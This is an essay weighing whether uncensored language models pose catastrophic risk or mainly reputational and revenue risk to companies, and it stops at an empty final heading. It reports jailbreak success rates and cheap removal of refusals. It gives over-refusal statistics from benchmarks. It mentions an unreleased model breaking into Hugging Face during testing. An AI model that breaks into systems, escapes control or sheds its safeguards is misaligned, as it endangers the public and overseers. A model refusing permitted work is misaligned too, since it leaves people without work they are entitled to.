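# Do uncensored language models pose a catastrophic risk, or mainly a risk to company reputation and revenue?

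## What an uncensored model is and what counts as a catastrophe

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained to refuse certain requests. For example, they will normally refuse to help with a nerve agent. An uncensored model is a language model that rarely or never refuses a request because of its content.

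Some people think refusals mainly protect the reputation and revenue of the companies that train the models, so a model without refusals would do little more than embarrass its maker. Others think a capable model without refusals could help someone kill many people, cripple essential systems or put AI beyond human control. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they have different models, and different sizes of disaster, in mind.

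### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, including books, web pages and computer code. They adjust its weights (billions of numerical parameters) until it predicts that text well. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned chemistry, programming and a good deal of offensive material, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

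Both habits come from further training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights so that well-rated answers become more likely. If the raters reward polite refusals of requests for bomb instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse them. Developers also test their own models with requests designed to make them misbehave, then train the models to resist, a practice that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe as adversarial training. OpenAI publishes its decisions about what its models should and should not do as the Model Spec. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, the company reorganised that document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation, and conceded that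 its models do not yet fully reflect it.

Refusal training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests but does not guarantee that it will. According to developers' figures, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, attackers given ten tries got past the defences of models released up to July 2025 about half the time. Models also refuse some harmless questions, and users complain about this.

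So companies add more layers of imperfect safeguards around the model, which engineers call defence in depth. Filters check requests and answers and block some of them. Automated monitors and human reviewers look for signs of abuse, and the company can close accounts. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under this policy, the company can argue that malicious users will fail because the model's refusals hold up under attack, because monitoring will catch those users before the harm grows too large, or because only trustworthy people get access. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also lists sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment.

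The outer layers work only while the developer, or a host it has licensed, runs the model. A closed model is available only in this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on a private machine, where the developer's filters, monitors and account bans don't apply. The only safeguards left are those created in training. One of these is data filtering, in which the developer leaves dangerous material out of the pre-training text so that the model lacks the knowledge rather than merely refusing to share it. Bengio and colleagues consider it promising against complex harms such as weapons development and weaker against simple ones such as offensive text. They add that it is hard to be sure of removing all the dangerous material from such large datasets.

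### Where unrestricted models come from

Base models are unrestricted because they were never trained to refuse. They are also awkward to use, since they may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Helpful-only models follow instructions as a finished chatbot does but have had no refusal training. Developers keep them in-house, mostly for testing. OpenAI, for example, commits to measuring dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. The most capable unrestricted models are probably helpful-only models.

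Most people use "uncensored" to mean an open-weight model that somebody altered after its release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey that found 3,471 original models of this kind on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses "uncensoring" to mean removing the refusals trained into the weights, not removing outside filters. The head of an AI security company told WXXI News, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to remove refusals. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough for home computers and far smaller than the leading systems.

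Customers can also use uncensored models through hosted services, without downloading anything. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker, reports that it refuses 2.2% of the time, and charges $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to one of its uncensored products. Such a service falls between open and closed models, because the model rarely refuses but the operator could still watch for abuse and ban people if it chose to.

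Another arrangement, which wouldn't usually be called uncensored, is to restrict who can use a model far more than what they can ask it. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to a model designed to find security flaws and work out how to exploit them.

### Willingness and ability

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply more often but adds no knowledge. A model that could not troubleshoot a laboratory procedure before the change still cannot do so afterwards, though it will now attempt an answer, which may sound very confident. The danger of an uncensored model therefore depends on what the underlying model can do.

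Someone who has removed a model's refusals may go on to train it on specialist material or connect it to software tools, which can make it more capable. OpenAI allows for this in its testing policy, under which evaluators are to use the best tools available, try additional training where the company plans to release the weights, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

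OpenAI's assessments show that the risk from a model without safeguards depends heavily on how capable it is. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Later that year, as Bengio and colleagues record, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. This is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models could help. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it announced in 2026, can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

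Without their refusals, an early 2025 model and Astra would both count as uncensored, but by the company's own account only Astra would be a serious candidate for large-scale harm. These are a developer's judgments about its own products, but the one about Astra is not obviously self-serving, because it led to stricter requirements.

Model abilities also change. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, a conclusion that the models people can download today pose little risk will soon be out of date.

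### Harm to companies, to people, and on a catastrophic scale

A chatbot that produces racist abuse or a bomb recipe can drive away its maker's customers, lead to lawsuits and attract regulators. These are harms to the company, and companies train chatbots to refuse such requests partly to avoid them.

Harm to individuals is distinct from catastrophe, and some of it is already happening. Parents have alleged that chatbots encouraged their children to hurt themselves, according to WXXI News, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails. Modified open-weight image generators, which are similar to uncensored language models, have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. These harms are grave, and someone could think they justify restricting such models without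 believing that the models pose a catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic harm means mass death or very large economic damage. A single refusal may prevent more than one kind of harm. For example, refusing to help with explosives spares the company a scandal and may also save a stranger's life. The fact that refusals serve a company's interest therefore doesn't show that they serve no other purpose.

Some harms also fall between harm to individuals and catastrophe. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known American tower. If such an attack killed 300 people, it would count as a catastrophe under some definitions but not others.

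### Two written thresholds

California's SB 53, a law of September 2025 on the most advanced AI models, contains one definition. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy. A "catastrophic risk" there is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

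- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar. Its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. Even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds", its thresholds are about 40 times California's for deaths and injuries and 200 times for economic damage.

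A few invented cases show what follows. The right-hand column considers scale alone.

| Invented case | Within SB 53's definition? | Large enough for OpenAI's "severe harm"? |
|---|---|---|
| A bomber uses a frontier model's advice on ordinary explosives and kills 300 people | No; ordinary explosives are not among the listed weapons | No |
| A group makes a nerve agent with a frontier model's expert-level help and kills 60 people | Yes | No |
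| A gang closely directs a frontier model through a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property | Probably not, because humans supervised it | No |
| A frontier model carries out the same cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Yes | No |
| A group spreads a disease with a frontier model's expert-level help and kills 100,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| A group does the same with help from a small uncensored model | No; the model is too small for the law | Yes |

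SB 53 does not cover the small model because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a quantity that only the largest developers reach. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. A hobbyist who strips the refusals from a frontier model would not normally become a "frontier developer", since that status depends on how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. But deployment under SB 53 includes making a model available for others to modify, so on a plain reading, a company that releases the weights of a frontier model has to consider what people will foreseeably do to them. The legislature warned in its findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

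Both thresholds are judgment calls, and both have changed. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The first version of OpenAI's policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same hundreds of billions of dollars but referred to "many individuals" rather than the thousands in the 2025 version. OpenAI also uses a lower threshold in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules. That document includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses, and explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. The Preparedness Framework's figures may change again, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

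Two people can therefore agree on every fact about uncensored models and still disagree about whether the models pose a catastrophic risk. If both expect such a model to contribute to a chemical attack that kills 60 people, and to nothing worse, they expect a catastrophe under California's definition but not under OpenAI's.

### Which models, in whose hands, compared with what

Whether uncensored models pose a catastrophic risk depends partly on how capable they are, because the term "uncensored model" covers both a chatbot on a home laptop and a frontier system with its refusals removed.

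Who uses the model also matters, and OpenAI's biological thresholds reflect this. The "High" level covers help that lets a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, while one route to the "Critical" level is help that lets an expert develop a dangerous new one. A model that makes no difference to a trained virologist might matter a great deal to a novice, or the reverse. Loss of control may involve no malicious user. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began inside OpenAI, when one of the company's unreleased models broke into the site during testing.

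People most often leave out what a model's risk is being compared with. SB 53 excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. OpenAI asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that it wasn't possible at that scale or cost with existing tools such as those of 2021. Both tests compare a model with a world without advanced AI. Someone deciding whether to release one more uncensored model has to compare it with the models already available, and the risk it adds to theirs (its marginal risk) may be much smaller.

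Once those details are specified, evidence can help answer the question: how much more likely is a disaster of a stated size if a given group of people can use a model of a given ability that never refuses requests than if they have only the tools they already have?

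## The case that refusals mainly protect companies

People who expect little danger from uncensored models often argue that companies train models to refuse in order to protect their reputations, and call this safety because it sounds better. A chatbot that praises a dictator, for example, makes headlines. There is good evidence that companies think this way about offensive and false output, but much weaker evidence that they think this way about weapons.

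### Hartford's defence of uncensored models

Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) gives four reasons for making models that don't refuse. Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, has released several such models.

Hartford's first reason is cultural. Many open-weight chatbots of the time had learned to converse from ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals too. Hartford thought they also picked up American popular culture, respect for American law and a liberal slant. He argued that every religious or political group deserves its own model, and that even if one set of values were correct, there would be no reason to assume it was OpenAI's. He set out to remove biased answers as well as refusals, but a reader commented that somebody has to decide which answers are biased, so the new model may lean another way. The cultural argument is also stronger for sex, religion and politics,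 where societies disagree, than for nerve agents, which hardly any society wants strangers to get help with.

Hartford's second reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. Novelists need to write about murderers and torturers, adults may want erotic role-play, and being curious about how a bomb works is very different from building one. His third reason is that a model running on his own computer should answer what he asks, just as his knife cuts what he wants and his toaster toasts when he wants. He adds that users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they are with a knife or a lighter.

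The ownership argument depends on the factual assumption that a model is more like a knife than a crate of explosives. Most countries let people own knives but restrict explosives, because one person with explosives can kill many others. The knife was probably the better comparison for the small models Hartford released in 2023, but the assumption needs to be checked again for each more capable model.

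The fourth reason is what Hartford calls composability, which means people should be able to start with an unrestricted model and add their own rules. He later told 404 Media, for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that he doesn't oppose alignment (his word for a model's trained refusals and values) but wants whoever runs the service to choose it. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then use the same model with different rules. This arrangement is sensible for honest operators, but a dishonest one could add no rules.

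Hartford thinks popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he mentions as a further benefit that alignment gives a company "political, legal, and PR protection". Anyone who cites his essay to show that refusals are only public relations is claiming more than he did.

### Would a worried company release the model at all?

A harder argument to answer comes from some people who do worry about AI catastrophes. They regard public chatbots' refusals as safety theatre, which reassures people without protecting them.

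Suppose a company trains a model that can do something harmful. It blocks the public from using that ability, but describes the model in enough detail for others to build something similar. A few months later, someone else releases a version without the blocks. Everyone now has the ability, but the company didn't release that version, so it escapes the blame and perhaps the lawsuits. According to the argument, a company that really believed the ability was dangerous would have kept the model to itself, so one that released it was probably protecting itself.

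People who argue this way also think refusals made for show do harm. Blocking an answer leaves the model's ability in place, and outsiders can't study faults they never see. The word "safety" also loses credibility, because someone whose harmless request for a picture was just refused on safety grounds may not listen when the same industry warns about human extinction. These critics want companies to say openly when they are blocking something to avoid being sued.

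The last suggestion seems right, but the inference about motive is hasty because it assumes that a company must either release a model to everyone or withhold it entirely. A company may think that an ability is dangerous in the hands of a few people and that filters, monitoring and account bans will stop most of them. It may also release the model only to customers it has checked, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, which is close to what the critics say a sincerely worried company would do. A rival also needs far more than a description to copy a leading model, because few organisations can pay for the training.

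Open-weight models have followed closely behind closed ones, so a closed model's refusals may only delay public access to a dangerous ability. The delay helps if people use the time to prepare, but it helps less than permanently keeping the ability from people who would misuse it.

The argument applies most strongly to companies that release their models' weights, because other people can then easily remove the refusals. If such a company believed its model could help someone kill thousands of people, refusal training would be a poor reason to think the release was safe. Refusals in open-weight models probably do more to protect ordinary users from unpleasant answers and the developer from embarrassment than to stop a determined attacker.

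### What bad outputs have cost

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a group of users exploited a weakness to make it tweet "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay before release, and by its account an earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users in China without a comparable scandal. Microsoft apologised and took Tay offline.

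Meta's public demonstration of Galactica lasted three days in November 2022. The language model was meant for scientists, and its training data included 48 million papers. People objected mainly that it stated falsehoods in a convincing scientific tone, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), though some of its output was also highly offensive. Willison (2023) quotes a team member who said that the eight people responsible were overstretched and had released "a base model without checks".

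The affair led Meta to restrict its next model, Llama, which researchers could get in February 2023 only by filling in a form. When someone asked why, Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun replied that people "threw vitriol at our face" over the previous model. This is unusually direct evidence that companies restrict models to protect themselves, because a senior employee gave criticism as the reason. The restriction failed about a week later, when somebody leaked Llama's weights.

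But bad output doesn't always hurt a company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods with confidence, as OpenAI warned at launch, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models did. She thought Meta had misjudged what people would expect of a research project.

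In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced inaccurate historical pictures, some of which showed Black, Native American or Asian people in place of white people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $96.9 billion in market value over the next few days, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Its share price fell 5.4%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) reports a loss of $80 billion in a single day.

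A fall in share price is different from lost revenue. Investors were also worried that Google was falling behind its competitors, so nobody can say how much of the fall the pictures caused. Google did take the matter seriously. Michigan Public (2024) quoted a note to staff in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes and more thorough testing before launches.

Google's embarrassment in the Gemini affair came partly from its own precautions. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the tool to avoid violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of ethnicities. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless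 requests. Even a company that cares only about its image therefore has reason to worry about refusing too much as well as too little.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and threatened Turkey's president, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Malay Mail (2025). The company deleted posts and apologised, and its statement, quoted in afaqs' *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour* (2025), blamed an update to code outside the underlying language model. If that is right, Grok's abilities were much the same before, during and after the scandal, so the posts are not evidence of how dangerous it was.

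The commercial damage to xAI seems to have been brief. Less than a week after the posts, the company announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles technology contracts for the US government, did leave xAI out of a group of AI partnerships it announced in August. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* relays a Wired report in which two employees said they believed the posts were the reason, though the agency hadn't confirmed it. By late September GSA (2025) had announced an agreement with xAI after all, at $0.42 for each government organisation that used Grok. (The later row over Grok's sexualised images was a separate matter.)

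### What refusals cost

Companies may also lose customers when their models refuse reasonable requests. Older tests suggest that the best models have nearly solved this problem, but a newer test still produces many refusals. XSTest, one of the older tests, contains harmless questions that look dangerous at first glance, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On its strictest count, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these prompts. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set that is harder to tell from genuine misuse. Test writers choose prompts that are likely to be wrongly refused, so an ordinary user would meet refusals much less often than the FalseReject results suggest.

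The same work separates a model's refusals from blocks by the filters around it. On another difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 17.4%, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the apparent over-caution came from the filter. Retraining the model would not remove those blocks, which matters for Hartford's complaint about legitimate uses.

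Biologists have a more serious complaint. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) on routine research and on requests with a hidden biological threat. The agents refused enough routine tasks that the authors consider the refusals a real burden on legitimate research. Companies' filters also blocked so many of the threatening requests that only a fraction of the runs got far enough for an agent to reason about the biology. Refusal rates varied widely between companies, and the authors conclude there is no consensus on how much research value is worth giving up for safety.

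Developers can, to some extent, refuse dangerous requests without refusing every related one. *BioTIER* (2026) criticises both refusing broad areas of biology and being too permissive. Its test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Of the high-risk requests, 249 relate to catastrophic harm and the rest to legitimate research that someone could exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on this test. Beam had the second-best score on the high-risk requests, 64.6%, and did only slightly worse than the others on the harmless ones. The developer was reporting on its own model, but the results suggest that much of the over-refusal in biology is avoidable.

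The scores also don't fit a simple account of motive. The second-ranked model missed more than a third of the high-risk set. A company determined to prevent biological attacks would want a better result, and so would a company determined to keep its name out of news about one. The scores may be low partly because developers compete to refuse less. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), they advertise lower rates of false refusal with each generation of models, although no shared body of evidence supports those claims for scientific work. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to weaken refusals as well as to train them.

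### Who gains from the warnings

Critics sometimes say that warnings of catastrophe, like refusals, mainly protect companies. If lawmakers ban downloadable models as too dangerous, customers who would have run one on their own machines will have to pay for a closed model instead. Strict rules may also favor large firms, which can afford compliance staff that start-ups cannot. A company that sells a closed model therefore stands to gain if people believe its warnings.

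This incentive is real, but it doesn't show that the warnings are insincere or false. California's SB 53 also fits the theory poorly, because a firm trying to drive out small competitors would have asked for a law that burdens them, and SB 53 doesn't. The law fits the theory better if the targets are large developers that release their weights, since it probably does burden them.

Some companies also have a financial interest in uncensored models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing power behind Dolphin, one of Hartford's uncensored models, 404 Media reported. The money was a grant, the firm took no stake, and Hartford said it had no control over the project. But he also said the firm planned a dinner for grant recipients in the hope of sparking ideas for start-ups, the kind of company it invests in. Start-ups that build on free models save the cost of training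 their own or paying a closed developer for access. Services such as Venice.ai sell access to uncensored models. Chip makers also gain when more people run models, because they sell the hardware.

A reader who dismisses a closed developer's warnings because of its commercial interests should be equally suspicious of reassurance from people who profit from open-weight models. The reader still has to use evidence to judge both sides' arguments about what the models can do.

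### Slurs, suicide and pathogens

A refusal can protect the public even if the company's only motive is to protect itself. An airline that maintains its engines only because a crash would bankrupt it still has well-maintained engines. How much a refusal protects the public depends on what would happen without it, which varies by the kind of refusal.

The critics' case is strongest for slurs. Anyone can write a slur without help, so a model that writes one adds little, although it might produce abuse in greater volume. Such abuse harms its victims, but the harm is nowhere near catastrophic. Companies have their models refuse these requests mostly to avoid a scandal like those over Tay and Grok.

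Suicide is different because the company's interest in refusing largely coincides with the user's. When the 404 Media reporter asked Dolphin about suicide methods, it first gave a warning and a helpline number, then described methods when he insisted. ChatGPT declined to answer. Its refusal protects OpenAI from a lawsuit, and it may also protect someone in a crisis who would have acted on an answer.

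Concern for a company's image explains little about why models refuse questions on pathogens. A detailed answer about virology doesn't look shocking on social media, and most journalists could not tell whether it was dangerous. Biology filters also irritate scientists who pay for the service. A company that cared only about embarrassing screenshots would probably relax those filters and concentrate on blocking slurs.

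Liability and regulation explain the filters better. A company whose model had helped with a biological attack could expect lawsuits and new laws, on top of the duties SB 53 already imposes. Fear of liability would also explain filters that block too much, because a company might be blamed for an attack but is unlikely to be sued for delaying a harmless experiment by a week. A company concerned only with public safety might install the same filters, but it would have more reason to let verified scientists past them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* recommends a different standard for a platform that serves such scientists than for a consumer chatbot open to anyone.

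Fear of being sued over a biological attack, unlike concern for image, implies that a company's managers, its lawyers or the lawmakers who regulate it think a model could contribute to one. Biology filters are therefore reasonable evidence that some of them take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the danger is real, because these people may all be mistaken. *RefusalBench* leaves open whether cautious filters mostly hinder research or prevent meaningful uplift, which is the improvement a model makes to someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already had.

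## The case that uncensored models add little danger

Some people think refusals do little to prevent a disaster, even if companies sincerely fear one. They accept that criminals misuse language models, but argue that a model without refusals gives criminals little they couldn't get elsewhere, and that most of what stops a catastrophic attack lies outside the model. The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University.

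### Six steps for measuring added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add compared with older technology, closed models or another stated baseline. Personalised phishing, in which a criminal tailors an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment, illustrates the method well.

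1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. For phishing, they might be low-skilled criminals who plan a campaign and have a model write the emails.
2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent tailored emails long before chatbots existed, so the analyst needs to know how much harm those emails already do.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters and protections built into operating systems stop many phishing attempts, whoever wrote the message.
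4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Showing that a model can write a convincing email is not enough. The analyst needs evidence that AI-written emails get past the defences more often, or that cheaper writing leads to more thefts.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of language models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that the effort of writing emails was holding criminals back. If writing was already cheap, a model saves them little.

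Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell, who argued that language models could greatly expand this kind of phishing. Hazell described the threat clearly and partly covered the existing risk and possible new defences. But he said little about how well existing defences work, and he didn't examine whether models help criminals get around them or state his assumptions. He may be right, but his paper alone doesn't show that people are in more danger than before.

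Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies they examined incomplete in this way. The exception was a study of child sexual abuse material made with open-weight image generators. They also made two preliminary assessments of their own, with different results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight generators had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find.

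The paper mainly concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, which is a weaker claim than that the risk is low. Its 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in openly shared models, but the six steps are reasonable whoever proposed them. The authors acknowledge that the method can't account for unforeseen dangers, and they don't analyze AI takeover.

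### Phishing emails are ordinary emails

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason to expect little from refusals. A phishing email might say that a project is due and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The only malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

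They think the same is true of biology, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. If they are right, an attacker can already get much of the available help by asking a mainstream chatbot innocent-looking questions, so removing its refusals helps the attacker less than it seems to.

The argument is weaker for requests that have few innocent uses. In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should often refuse to make any nudes, because a model can't tell whether the subject of a sexual image consented. The same reasoning supports refusing everyone detailed advice on spreading a nerve agent, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it.

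### Accidents, casual misuse and determined attackers

How much refusals help also depends on who is asking. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit alignment training with making chatbots fit for public use, because earlier models could produce bigoted text in response to an innocent prompt. The training also discourages casual misuse, such as a teenager generating dozens of bullying messages.

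People who hold this view think that training models to refuse is useless against anyone with programming skill or a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Society therefore has to prepare for uncensored models, whatever the leading companies do.

This seems right about governments and well-organised criminals. But the essay's argument also depended on ordinary people using finished products rather than installing and modifying a model themselves. Services such as Venice.ai have since made that work unnecessary. Some casual users are also dangerous. Biosecurity experts may worry most about a novice who has no money or accomplices and wants to kill many people. If a model could make up for what that person lacks, refusals would be stopping someone very dangerous.

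In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They want society to become more resilient to its misuse instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, so restriction would be hard to enforce and would fail badly if someone leaked a model's weights. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks do their damage, by improving email filters, browsers and staff training to stop phishing, and by checking who buys the materials for biological weapons.

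### Materials, skill, money and intent

The most important argument for expecting few catastrophes is that attackers mostly lack things other than information. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment, keep the organisms alive without getting infected, and spread them. This takes money and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about biological weapons is already online.

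Intent also limits attacks, because few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Most of those who have tried to kill on a smaller scale have used simpler weapons. A model that answers every question doesn't create the wish to do harm, at least in most users.

Some early research supported the argument. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred OpenAI's study, one of the two, to earlier work that had no internet comparison, but objected that it measured a few hours of searching and not whether AI helps someone obtain a laboratory and supplies. This also makes the result less reassuring, because the study can't rule out that models help with those later steps.

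A calculation with invented numbers shows when the bottleneck argument works. Suppose someone planning a biological attack has a 90% chance of finding adequate instructions, then a 10% chance of getting the materials, then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.45%. A model that guarantees the person finds the instructions raises this only to 0.5%. But a model that helps with the laboratory work, raising the chance of completing it from 5% to 20%, quadruples the overall chance to 1.8%.

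The argument is therefore strong against the fear that models will reveal secret recipes, but much weaker if models can teach practical skills or correct mistakes during the work. Only experiments can show whether they can. The calculation also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, because halving an attacker's chance of getting materials halves the overall chance of success, however good the model is.

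### A comparison that keeps moving

A model's marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares it with, and the usual baseline changes every few months. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this baseline a moving target. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety tests.

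If each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the previous one did, every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. But after ten releases, an attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start, even though nobody decided to accept that increase.

Analysts using Kapoor and colleagues' method can avoid this mistake because they choose the reference point. For assessing the danger of uncensored models as a whole, the right reference point is a world without them.

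### Evidence that nobody has collected

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. But criminals who did so on private machines might have left no record. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and notes that the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. The absence of known cases is therefore only modest evidence of safety, especially for a kind of disaster that would be rare anyway.

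In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open-weight models, monitor them, or accept or promote them. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the models then available, while keeping the option of later restrictions. NTIA's *Open model weights report* concedes that its findings offer relatively little insight into future models. NTIA also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, although its recommendation to wait depended on someone gathering evidence about them.

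Federal policy changed in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners get them. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and that the order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

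In August, officials told leading AI companies that the scheme would not test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt model might still face review if its abilities jumped. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, and it remained unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

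The exemption doesn't mean officials have found open-weight models safe. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would strangle growth. Other officials have considered restrictions. As reported, the policy follows NTIA's advice not to restrict open-weight models, but it leaves them out of a testing scheme that could have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted.

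### When the model carries out the attack

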